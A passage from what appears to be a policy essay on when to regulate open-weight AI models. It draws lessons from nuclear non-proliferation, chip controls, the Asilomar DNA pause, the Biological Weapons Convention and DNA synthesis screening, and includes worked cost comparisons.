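Legislators can try to prevent the false belief by being open about a rule's limits. The American packaging law of 1970, quoted in *Chasing red herrings*, states that special packaging need not keep out every child. Safe Kids (2020) likewise warns parents that child-resistant packaging "is not child-proof". But if Viscusi was right about the 1970s, parents relaxed even though the disclaimer was already law, and few of them had probably read the statute. A candid AI law would have to make its limits known to the people who decide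 on other precautions, for example by requiring an annual public estimate of how many capable models come from developers it can't reach.

### Adding lost precautions to the comparison

The earlier comparison of acting early with waiting left out false assurance. Let a be the share of the harm H that comes back because an early rule leads people to drop other precautions. The expected total for a government that acts early becomes

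C + pH(1 − e + a).

Assume that a late rule has no such effect, since people will already be alarmed by then. Acting early is then better when

C(1 − p) < pH(e − f − a).

With the same invented numbers as before (H = 100, C = 5, p = 0.2, f = 0.1) and an early rule that prevents half the harm, the left side is 4 and the right side is 20 × (0.4 − a). The two are equal when a is 0.2.

| Harm that returns (a) | Expected total if the government acts early | Against waiting (19) and never acting (20) |
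|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | Better than both |
| 0.1 | 17 | Better than both |
| 0.2 | 19 | Level with waiting |
| 0.25 | 20 | Worse than waiting, level with never acting |
| 0.3 | 21 | Worse than both |

Waiting would become the better choice only if people grew careless enough to undo more than two-fifths of the protection the rule provides. In CDC's poisoning figures, the share undone was at most a ninth. For lighters it was probably less than a fifth, even if carelessness accounts for the whole gap between the 87% drop in children who could work the test lighter and the 71% drop in injuries. At those rates, false assurance alone would rarely overturn the case for an early rule that works. Viscusi's estimate for painkillers is the exception, because he found no protective effect that lost precautions could offset.

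The margin shrinks quickly as enforcement weakens. If two-fifths of the harm comes from developers beyond the law's reach, e falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The two sides are then equal even if no one relaxes their precautions, and any loss of precautions makes waiting better. But a can also be negative. If the same weak rule prompted hospitals and software companies to take precautions that prevented another tenth of the harm, the right side would rise from 4 to 6, and acting early would again be better.

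## What nuclear governance shows

Governments have tried to stop nuclear weapons from spreading since 1945. Some of their rules came before the weapons had spread, others came decades later, and one failed for years without inspectors noticing. People on both sides of the AI dispute cite this history. The writer Sebastian Mallaby wants an AI equivalent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* answers that the treaty did not stop the spread of the bomb.

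### The American plan of 1946

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. Governments had 49 months to agree on a rule while only one country had the weapon. UK AISI estimates that the comparable period for hacking is four to seven months.

American officials started quickly. In January 1946 the secretary of state set up a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, and by March its consultants, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, had written a detailed plan. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the consultants did not trust inspections alone, so they proposed a United Nations authority that would own all the uranium mines and run every plant with a military use. Countries could still have nuclear power stations, using "denatured" fuel supplied by the authority.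 The authority would spread its plants around the world so that no country would hold most of them if the agreement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in stages.

The plan contained a technical mistake. The consultants believed that treating nuclear fuel could make it permanently unusable in bombs, which is impossible. People who favour waiting expect errors like this in early rules, and this one came from some of the best-informed people in the field.

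Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to negotiate at the UN, presented a harsher version in June. It left mining and refining to private companies, prescribed "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, and removed the Security Council veto in atomic matters. It also required a survey of Soviet resources before the United States had to reveal anything comparable. The Soviet Union replied days later with a plan to destroy all atomic bombs within three months and let each country punish its own violators. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was understood as a veto.

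The Soviet Union refused the plan partly because of the order of its stages. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that under the plan it would have to give up both first. Inspectors could also have found targets for American bombers. In any case, Stalin had committed himself after Hiroshima to building a bomb. Andrei Gromyko, who presented the Soviet plan, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

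Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes. They see a basic conflict between transparency and security. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to the Soviets like preparation for an attack. American support was also thin, and by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe think an agreement might have been possible only if circumstances had been very different, for example if Stalin had died in 1945. They also warn that this is a single case, and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one.

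The plan failed because neither country would accept being the weaker one during the transition. Lack of time was not the cause, since a draft was ready more than three years before the Soviet test. Their refusal is a bad sign for any AI treaty that starts with American inspectors in Chinese laboratories, but it matters less for a domestic law, which needs no rival's consent. Today's great powers know more about each other than those of 1946 did, but the negotiators of 1946 had seen what the weapon did to two cities, and AI has produced no comparable disaster.

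### Secrecy

The United States also tried to keep others from learning how to build a bomb. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 made it a crime to share a broad class of nuclear information, even with allies. Britain had merged its bomb project into the American one during the war and now lost access to the results. The British government decided in January 1947 to build a bomb anyway, and tested it in October 1952. The law probably delayed Britain, because its scientists had to repeat work others had already done. It also strengthened the argument in London for an independent bomb. Congress relaxed the law for Britain in 1958, after the British had tested a hydrogen bomb.

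The law came too late to keep the most useful secrets from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had described the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. The American government had also given away information in August 1945, when it published the Smyth Report, an official account of how the project worked. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project and was usually obsessed with secrecy, had supported publication because he thought the report would be of little use to the Soviets. He later cut a reference to an unexpected reactor problem from the second edition, but Soviet officials compared the two editions and noticed the cut.

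Officials also misjudged how long their lead would last. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had written in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Few people in government agreed. As late as 1948 Groves compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile, and one war plan assumed that the American monopoly would probably last until 1956. The Soviet test surprised most intelligence and military planners. As with Anthropic's 2024 warning, a fairly accurate forecast existed, but it did not persuade most of the people who could have acted on it.

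Even with stolen designs, the Soviet Union needed four years to build a bomb, because it had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. A historian cited by Zaidi and Dafoe estimates that its programme cost more than the American one. Someone who steals a model's weights does not have to do any equivalent work.

### Bans on weapons that few countries wanted

Some early nuclear bans held. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 banned military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent and let its members inspect one another's stations. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned countries from putting nuclear weapons in orbit or on the Moon, and the Seabed Treaty of 1971 banned them from fixing such weapons to the ocean floor beyond a coastal zone. No country is known to have placed a nuclear weapon where these treaties forbid it.

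Countries that joined the Antarctic and seabed bans gave up very little. A missile base in Antarctica would have been expensive to supply and far from most targets. A missile on the seabed would have been worse than one on a submarine, which can move and which the Seabed Treaty did not ban.

Space is a better test, because both superpowers had some interest in weapons there. In 1962 an American nuclear test about 400 kilometres above the Pacific damaged several satellites. The Soviet Union later deployed a missile designed to carry a warhead through part of an orbit before bringing it down. The United States did not treat this as a breach of the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, partly because the Soviets had tested the system without nuclear warheads. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, which Russia denied. The ban has survived,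 but countries have come close to breaking it where they saw a military advantage.

An early ban on something few people want can still be worthwhile. Governments can agree on it before generals and manufacturers have a programme to defend, and it may restrain a later government that wants the weapon more. AI has had one such agreement, though it is not binding. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither had proposed giving that decision to a machine. Publishing weights is different, because many developers already do it and benefit from it. These treaties are therefore a poor precedent for a rule on open-weight models, but a better one for banning uses of AI that no country yet values.

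### A treaty after five countries had tested

New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* traces the idea behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a 1961 UN resolution, sponsored by Ireland, that called on nuclear states not to pass on their weapons and on other states not to acquire them. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, it took China's test in October 1964, which surprised both superpowers, to make the United States and the Soviet Union work together on a treaty. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970.

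By then five countries had tested a bomb, and the treaty did not reverse that. It counts as nuclear states only those that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967, according to Reuters' *Factbox-What is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026). Those five agreed to work towards disarmament. Every other country that joined renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in return for a right to civilian nuclear energy.

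| Country | First test | Years after the first American test | Position under the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 0 | Nuclear state |
| Soviet Union, now Russia | 1949 | 4 | Nuclear state |
| Britain | 1952 | 7 | Nuclear state |
| France | 1960 | 15 | Nuclear state, joined in 1992 |
| China | 1964 | 19 | Nuclear state, joined in 1992 |
| Israel | None announced | Unknown | Never joined |
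| India | 1974 | 29 | Never joined |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 53 | Never joined |
| North Korea | 2006 | 61 | Joined in 1985, left in 2003 |

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he could imagine 15, 20 or 25 countries having nuclear weapons in the 1970s. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) counts nine in January 2026. South Africa also built a few bombs, then dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991.

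The comparison makes the treaty look a little more effective than it may have been, because Kennedy was describing a danger he wanted to prevent, and the fact that it did not happen doesn't show what prevented it. The pace of spread is a somewhat better measure. Six countries built a bomb in the 23 years before the treaty, counting Israel, which most historians think had one by then. Four have done so in the 58 years since: India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. The pace fell from about one country every four years to one every fourteen or fifteen. But the countries with the strongest motives and the most advanced industries probably went first, so the pace might have slowed without a treaty.

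### How much the treaty itself achieved

Countries choose whether to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes its effect hard to measure. Suppose the treaty has no effect, and 20 of 100 countries want a bomb and will try to build one. Five of those 20 join for appearances, and 70 of the 80 countries that don't want a bomb also join. Then 5 of the 75 members (7%) will try to build a bomb, compared with 15 of the 25 non-members (60%), so a simple comparison would make the treaty look extremely effective.

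CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that, of 13 statistical studies that looked for a link between the treaty and fewer weapons programmes, six found one and seven found mixed results or nothing significant. Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) made the most careful attempt to estimate the treaty's causal effect. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, then compared members with non-members that looked similar on that and other measures. They put the annual chance that a country would pursue nuclear weapons at 1.14% for members and 6.65% for non-members.

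Fuhrmann and Lupu's method can only match countries on traits that researchers can observe. A government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to look like one that doesn't, so some of the difference may still come from which countries chose to join the treaty, not from the treaty itself. They calculated that a hidden factor would need to have quite a large effect to reverse their result. CSIS regards their study as the most credible statistical answer so far, but suspects that no data could fully settle the question.

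American power is a rival explanation. Bell et al. (2023) list West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan among the governments that the United States coerced or persuaded into giving up their programmes. The Washington Free Beacon argues that most American allies held back because they trusted the United States to defend them, and that the treaty made little difference. It adds that four more countries have acquired the bomb since ratification. This is weaker evidence against the treaty than it seems, because India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so it didn't bind them. North Korea is the only member that went on to build a bomb, and it left the treaty three years before its first test.

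American pressure and the treaty also worked together. Inspectors gave governments information that helped them decide when to threaten or impose sanctions, and a country that had signed was easier to accuse. The treaty may also have held back governments that inherited it. CSIS describes a country whose leaders join without wanting a bomb but whose later leaders want one. The later leaders would have to expel the inspectors first, which would alert everyone else.

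*Signing Away the Bomb* (2022) adds that compliance depends on the treaty's reputation. Its statistical tests support the idea that members are more likely to comply after years with few violations, and more likely to cheat when they see others cheating. By the same reasoning, a country is more willing to join a strict treaty that looks effective, since giving up nuclear weapons is dangerous when neighbours may cheat. Binding AI rules could also benefit from a good reputation, but only after they had built up a record of compliance.

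The treaty probably slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, though nobody knows by how much. It came 23 years after the first bomb but could still help, because a sixth or seventh country could not copy existing bombs. It had to build its own mines, reactors or enrichment plants while inspectors and spies watched.

### How governments repaired rules that had failed

India's nuclear test of May 1974 exposed a gap in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India had not broken because it had never joined. Canada had supplied the reactor in which India made the plutonium, and the United States had supplied heavy water for it, both on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

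The main exporting countries, which became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, began meeting in London the following year and published common rules for nuclear sales in 1978. Members apply these rules through their own export laws, not under a treaty. The rules could not take back India's plutonium, but they made it harder for other countries to buy a reactor or a reprocessing plant without inspections.

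Pakistan got around export controls by buying parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from many different companies. It used designs that the metallurgist A. Q. Khan had brought home from his work in the Netherlands. Khan's network later sold designs and equipment to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya's case is the closest nuclear equivalent of leaked model weights. The country got centrifuge parts and even drawings of a bomb, but it still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its program in 2003.

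Iraq, which had belonged to the treaty since 1969, exposed a more serious weakness by secretly working on a bomb while accepting regular inspections. This emerged in 1991, after the Gulf War. CSIS reports that investigators found a complete weapon design and about 36.3 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kilograms the IAEA considers enough for one bomb. Experts later concluded that Iraq might have been less than a year from a test.

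The inspectors had checked whether Iraq's declarations were correct but paid little attention to whether they were complete. Iraq declared some buildings and did its weapons work in others. Each clean inspection report therefore gave a misleading picture of the country's nuclear work, even though it accurately described what the inspectors had seen.

This failure was hard to see, which is one condition for false assurance. It is less certain that anyone dropped another precaution because of that assurance. Israel was not reassured, and bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Western companies sold Iraq useful equipment throughout the 1980s. Iraq's good standing under the treaty made the sales easier to defend, but the companies' governments also wanted Iraq to hold out in its war with Iran.

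Between 1991 and 1993 the IAEA's board confirmed that inspectors had to look for undeclared material as well. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. CSIS counted 133 countries that had concluded one. In Brookings' *Experts assess the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, one contributor credits the approach with making inspections under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal much more effective. But a country can refuse the protocol, and the IAEA largely missed a Syrian reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007.

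Repairing the rules took six years, from the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme to the protocol. That delay was tolerable because nuclear programmes take many years and the war had stopped Iraq's. For an AI ability that spread as fast as hacking does, six years could be at least ten times as long as it takes to pass from closed to open-weight models.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that AI is a "normal technology", write for the Knight First Amendment Institute that once the nuclear regime existed, governments did not have to rebuild it every few years. They expect AI rules, by contrast, to need constant tightening. The difference is real but smaller than they suggest, because governments had to make major repairs to the nuclear regime after India's test and again after the discoveries in Iraq.

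Finding a violation does not settle how to respond either. In September 2026, Reuters reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany had proposed reporting Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, for breaching its obligations. By October, with the United States at war with Iran, Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) described Iran as undecided about staying in the treaty. The treaty's members had already failed to agree at their review conference in May. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) blames a deadlock over Iran and notes that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also broke down over a single regional dispute. If *Signing Away the Bomb* is right about reputation, an Iranian exit would weaken the treaty well beyond Iran.

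### Uranium and files

NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?* lists three things that may help make an arms agreement viable: detecting a serious violation, detecting it in time, and responding to it. All three work fairly well for nuclear material, but at least two work badly for published weights.

Making bomb material takes large plants and unusual equipment, which inspectors and satellites can often find, though they sometimes fail to, as in Iraq and Syria. Inspectors can also weigh the material a country has and notice if some is missing. Anyone can see a public release of model weights, but a private copy leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing.

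The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium within about a month, because a country would need time to turn it into a weapon. Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes of model weights would take only about six hours to download over a one-gigabit connection, and the copy would then be ready to use.

A government that finds a secret nuclear plant can impose sanctions, negotiate its closure or, as Israel did twice, bomb it. Under inspection, Iraq and Libya gave up equipment that they could not easily replace, but inspectors cannot collect published model weights in the same way.

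Zaidi and Dafoe name other differences. States ran the early nuclear programmes, while private companies lead in AI and many more people have the relevant knowledge. Controlling the nuclear supply chain also disrupted relatively little ordinary industry. And a country that can already retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, so it can accept a limit. With AI, nobody can identify a level at which more capability stops being useful.

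### Whether chips can take the place of uranium

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that AI chips now have a strategic importance similar to uranium's. They want governments to know where advanced chips are, stop smuggling, and use chips that can report their location. They aim to keep powerful AI from terrorists and small hostile states. They don't expect chip controls to restrain a great power. For that, they rely on the threat that rivals would sabotage a dangerous project.

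Kapoor and Narayanan reply that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. They write that rivals can match the best models within months, so controls can delay wide access by a few months at most, and governments should put resilience first.

| | Bomb material | Published weights | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a holder copy it? | No | Yes, at almost no cost | No |
| Who can produce it? | A few countries with large plants | Any developer able to train the model | A few manufacturers |
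| How much does a misuser need? | About 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium | One copy | Thousands to train a strong model, far fewer to run one |
| Does it have ordinary uses? | Few | Very many | Very many |
| Can a government seize it? | Yes | Only some copies | Yes, if it can find them |
| Does it lose its value? | Hardly at all | When better models appear | Within several years |

Chips are easier to control than fissile material in one respect. Stolen plutonium remains dangerous for thousands of years, but chips become outdated, so even a late rule gradually becomes more effective as old chips go out of use.

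The quantities are less favourable. About 2,000 chips could have trained Kimi K2.5 in 100 days. If the world had, say, 10 million such chips, inspectors would have to notice when one in 5,000 went missing. Physics also sets a fairly stable minimum for the uranium in a bomb, while developers keep finding ways to train a model with less computation. Another tenfold saving would cut the 2,000 chips to 200, which would fit in 25 servers.

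The publication of model weights is a larger problem for chip controls. A terrorist group that wanted to train its own model would need chips, much as a would-be nuclear state needs uranium. But it has no reason to train one if it can download a better one and rent the machines to run it. The nuclear equivalent would be a country with an enrichment plant that could give everyone else a bomb without depleting its own supply. Export controls on uranium would not have stopped the spread of weapons under those conditions. Chip controls can slow the developers who might publish a dangerous model, but they can't replace a rule on publishing it.

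A suppliers' club for chips would also lack the support of America's main rival, which the nuclear one had. The Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group because, like the United States, it did not want more countries to get nuclear weapons. China is the main target of American chip controls, so it has a strong reason to build its own supply. It would have little reason to join the club unless it came to fear the spread of dangerous models as much as the Soviet Union feared the spread of the bomb.

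## What biological governance shows

Biology is in some ways a closer guide to open-weight AI than nuclear technology is. Nuclear controls depend on a scarce metal, while much of the danger in biology lies in knowledge, which people can copy as easily as model weights. Biological rules have also varied more in their timing. Some came before anyone knew whether the research was dangerous, and others came decades after the tools had spread.

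### The pause of 1974

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, making recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with genes from a tumour virus when a colleague, Robert Pollack, objected because he feared the genes might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg could not be sure that his staff were safe, so he paused the work, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

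Some scientists resented such caution. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who told a 1973 meeting that precautions would mean fewer grants and slower progress against cancer, and that researchers who believed in that goal ought to accept some risk.

*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other would put DNA from animal viruses into a form that bacteria could copy. The eleven signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research might never happen. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine says all of them observed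 the pause.

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether to end a voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. They did not all agree. In *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported that most of the work should go ahead, with safety measures that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. The measures would be strict at first and change as evidence came in. The organisers wanted scientists to keep postponing a few experiments that looked too dangerous to do with the equipment of the time.

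The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in July 1976. The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a physical containment level, P1 to P4, and a biological containment level, EK1 to EK3.

| Level | What the laboratory had to do |
|---|---|
| P1 | Follow standard practice for handling microbes |
| P2 | Take a few extra precautions, such as avoiding sprays and mists |
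| P3 | Keep the whole laboratory under negative air pressure |
| P4 | Use airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out |
| EK1 | Use the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which is unlikely to settle in the gut |
| EK2 | Use a weakened strain, of which about one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside |
| EK3 | Use a weakened strain and confirm its safety by feeding it to animals |

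Physical and biological containment backed each other up. A litre of dense culture can hold around a trillion bacteria, so spilling a litre of an EK2 strain, which was weakened to survive poorly outside the laboratory, could still leave about 10,000 survivors. The laboratory therefore needed physical barriers as well.

The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA came out in 1976, two years after the letter in which scientists called for a pause on some experiments. California took about as long to get from introducing SB 1047 to having SB 53 in effect. The delay in biology did little harm because scientists had stopped the most worrying experiments while the guidelines were being written, but open-weight developers have not agreed to a similar pause.

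### How the rules came down again

The feared microbes never appeared, and NIH relaxed the guidelines, though doing so took some effort. The first major revision was ready in December 1978, according to Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. In January 1980, NIH lowered the physical containment requirements for many experiments with the standard *E. coli* strain, which about 80% of all studies used, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

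NIH substantially loosened its recombinant DNA guidelines within four years of issuing them, although critics of early regulation say that governments seldom undo their rules. NIH could loosen them because they were not law. An advisory committee discussed each proposed change in public, and the NIH director then decided. Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA and passed none, though Cambridge, Massachusetts, adopted its own ordinance in 1977.

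NIH could also enforce the guidelines by withdrawing funding, since it paid for the vast majority of the research. There were few laboratories, and their scientists were used to taking advice from NIH committees. In Europe, *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* reports, scientific advisers compared the American guidelines with British ones in 1976 and left each country to choose. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) add in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that even private companies without NIH money complied voluntarily. Complying was a minor inconvenience for those companies, whereas an open-weight developer that agreed not to publish its best model might lose its main way of attracting customers. No public agency pays for that developer's training runs, so none could enforce the agreement by withdrawing funding.

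Imperiale and Casadevall call the episode a remarkable success but think the original fears were greatly overstated. In terms of the earlier worked comparison, scientists accepted the burden of an early rule for a danger that turned out to be small. The burden was also small, because the full pause lasted seven months and the rules were easy to change. Berg later suggested that the caution helped the field by reassuring the public. But nobody found out whether the guidelines would have contained a dangerous organism, so Asilomar is better evidence that scientists can agree on early rules than that such rules prevent disasters.

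### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, a month after the Asilomar meeting. Its members, now 189 countries, promise not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but nobody inspects the countries to check that they comply. A member that suspects another of breaking the promise can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

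Verifying a ban on biological weapons would have been difficult. A nuclear inspector can look for missing uranium, but a vaccine factory can use much of the same equipment to make weapons, and a few microbes can grow into a large stockpile. The United States accepted a treaty without inspections partly because it had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and thought such weapons had little military value.

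The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its documents. In April 1974, two years after signing, it created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories that worked on biological weapons. Biopreparat employed 30,000 to 40,000 people who, among other things, engineered bacteria to resist antibiotics, which is close to what Berg and his co-signatories had asked the world's scientists not to do. Because this work was secret, the 1974 pause looked universal to people who could see only open research.

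In spring 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory and said so in 1980, but could not prove it. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned for the ban on biological weapons, found the Soviet explanation plausible in the 1980s. He could investigate in Sverdlovsk only after the Soviet Union collapsed. His team found that on a single day in April, most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site. By then, President Yeltsin had admitted that the military was responsible.

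The Soviet Union hid the size of its programme for fifteen years, until defectors revealed it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, reached Britain in 1989 and described a programme ten times as large as Western intelligence had suspected. British and American experts then visited some of the sites and concluded that the work was illegal. In 1992 Kanatjan Alibekov, the programme's second most senior scientist, confirmed its scale.

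### Whether the treaty did harm

The treaty clearly protected people less than it seemed to. False assurance also requires that somebody dropped a precaution because of the treaty, which is harder to show. The United States gave up its biological weapons before the treaty existed. Its intelligence agencies did not trust the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the American government publicly accused the Soviets of cheating. Western countries might have bought more vaccines and drugs if they had known how large Biopreparat was, but they might have underestimated it even without a treaty, since the Soviet Union would still have had reasons to keep it secret.

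In 1991 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a group of experts to study verification measures, and from 1995 they negotiated a protocol that would have required countries to declare relevant sites and accept visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the visits would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the secrets of drug companies and of American defensive research. Supporters replied that even imperfect visits would make cheating harder and more expensive. The talks collapsed, and the treaty still has no inspectors.

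Iraq provides some evidence for both sides. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors spent four years looking for a biological weapons programme that Iraq denied having. They found that it had imported far more nutrient medium, the food microbes grow on, than its hospitals could explain, and in 1995 Iraq admitted to the programme. Inspection can work in biology, but these inspectors had powers that a defeated country could not refuse, and few governments would grant them voluntarily.

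Imperiale and Casadevall defend the treaty as a norm, a shared standard that shapes behaviour even when nobody enforces it. They point out that there is no documented case of one country attacking another with a biological agent in the treaty's first 50 years. But such attacks were also rare before 1975, and a 1925 treaty had already banned the use of germ weapons in war. A better argument is that no government now openly claims a right to possess these weapons. The Soviet Union went to great trouble to hide Biopreparat, and its leaders had to promise to close it once they were caught. That success is incomplete, because the US State Department still judges that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes.

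The Soviet case is more relevant to rules about what happens inside a laboratory or data centre than to a ban on releasing weights, because developers publish weights openly. If a treaty limited the training of dangerous models but had no inspectors, a government could hide a training run among ordinary commercial work, much as the Soviet Union hid weapons research in civilian institutes.

### Restricting research after publication

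In 2011 two research groups altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Biologists call such work gain-of-function research because it gives a pathogen a new property, often to learn which natural strains deserve attention. An American advisory board asked the journals to leave out the details but later changed its mind, and both groups published in 2012.

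In October 2014, more than two years after the influenza papers of 2012 were published, the US government paused funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and two kinds of coronavirus. The pause followed a series of accidents at federal laboratories. In December 2017, the government lifted it and began to review such proposals one at a time. The pause may have prevented new discoveries and new accidents, but it could not undo the publication of the 2012 papers.

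President Trump ordered a stricter policy on high-risk life sciences research in May 2025, and the government published it on 28 July 2026. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. UCSF's *NIH Announces U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* explains that the policy replaces the earlier system of review. The planned start is mid-November, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026) reports that the policy bars federal money for seven kinds of experiment and that anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

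Even some supporters of tighter control dislike the wording. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, told reporters that the policy could be too loose or too strict. It covers all pathogens, not only those that might cause a pandemic. About half of the 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks.

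The policy depends on federal funding, as the 1976 guidelines did, and no law backs it. That worked well when NIH funded nearly all the research, but private laboratories can now do much of it. A government working group will consider whether to extend controls to them. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will monitor AI in biology but have not banned it.

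### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories can order DNA made to specification from companies. In 2002 scientists chemically synthesised poliovirus, which made it obvious that criminals might misuse such services. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps. Companies began comparing orders with lists of dangerous sequences and checking who their customers were. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* dates the first comprehensive federal guidance to 2010 and a requirement for federally funded buyers to 2024.

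The White House replaced that requirement on 5 November 2026, 24 years after the poliovirus experiment. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new system. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify customers, screen orders with software that a federal agency has tested, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New machines must block jobs that have not passed the software's screening. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

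In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), the biologist Drew Endy called the new US rules on synthetic DNA real progress, but he and other experts also listed gaps. The rules do not cover private buyers. They apply to new machines, but many older ones are already in laboratories, and the rules only encourage manufacturers to buy those back. The agency that has to write the standards and test the software may not get enough money to do so, and a later president could withdraw the policy.

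Congress could close some of these gaps with a law that covers every supplier. Researchers and former White House officials called for one in June, in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), and large American suppliers support it because careful companies now compete with careless ones that have lower costs. Both chambers have a bill, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists the House version as still in committee. Both bills will lapse unless this Congress passes them before the next one meets in January. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks American rules could also spread abroad, since foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers. Britain, the EU and New Zealand have started parallel efforts.

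Screening has to be very widespread to work well. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a foundation that works on biological threats. It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies to the suppliers that screen, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier would fail 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time. Someone who could try five suppliers without consequences would still have a 1 − 0.72⁵ = 81% chance of getting at least one order through. The duty to report suspicious orders therefore matters as much as the duty to refuse them, because the first failed attempt could lead to a police investigation.

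New techniques are also weakening the control. Monrad and colleagues write that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate unless the companies improve them, and that screening may have to become a lower priority if it stops being robust. They are optimistic about the planned improvements. Still, a rule that took 24 years to write may need revising soon after it takes effect.

### Mirror bacteria

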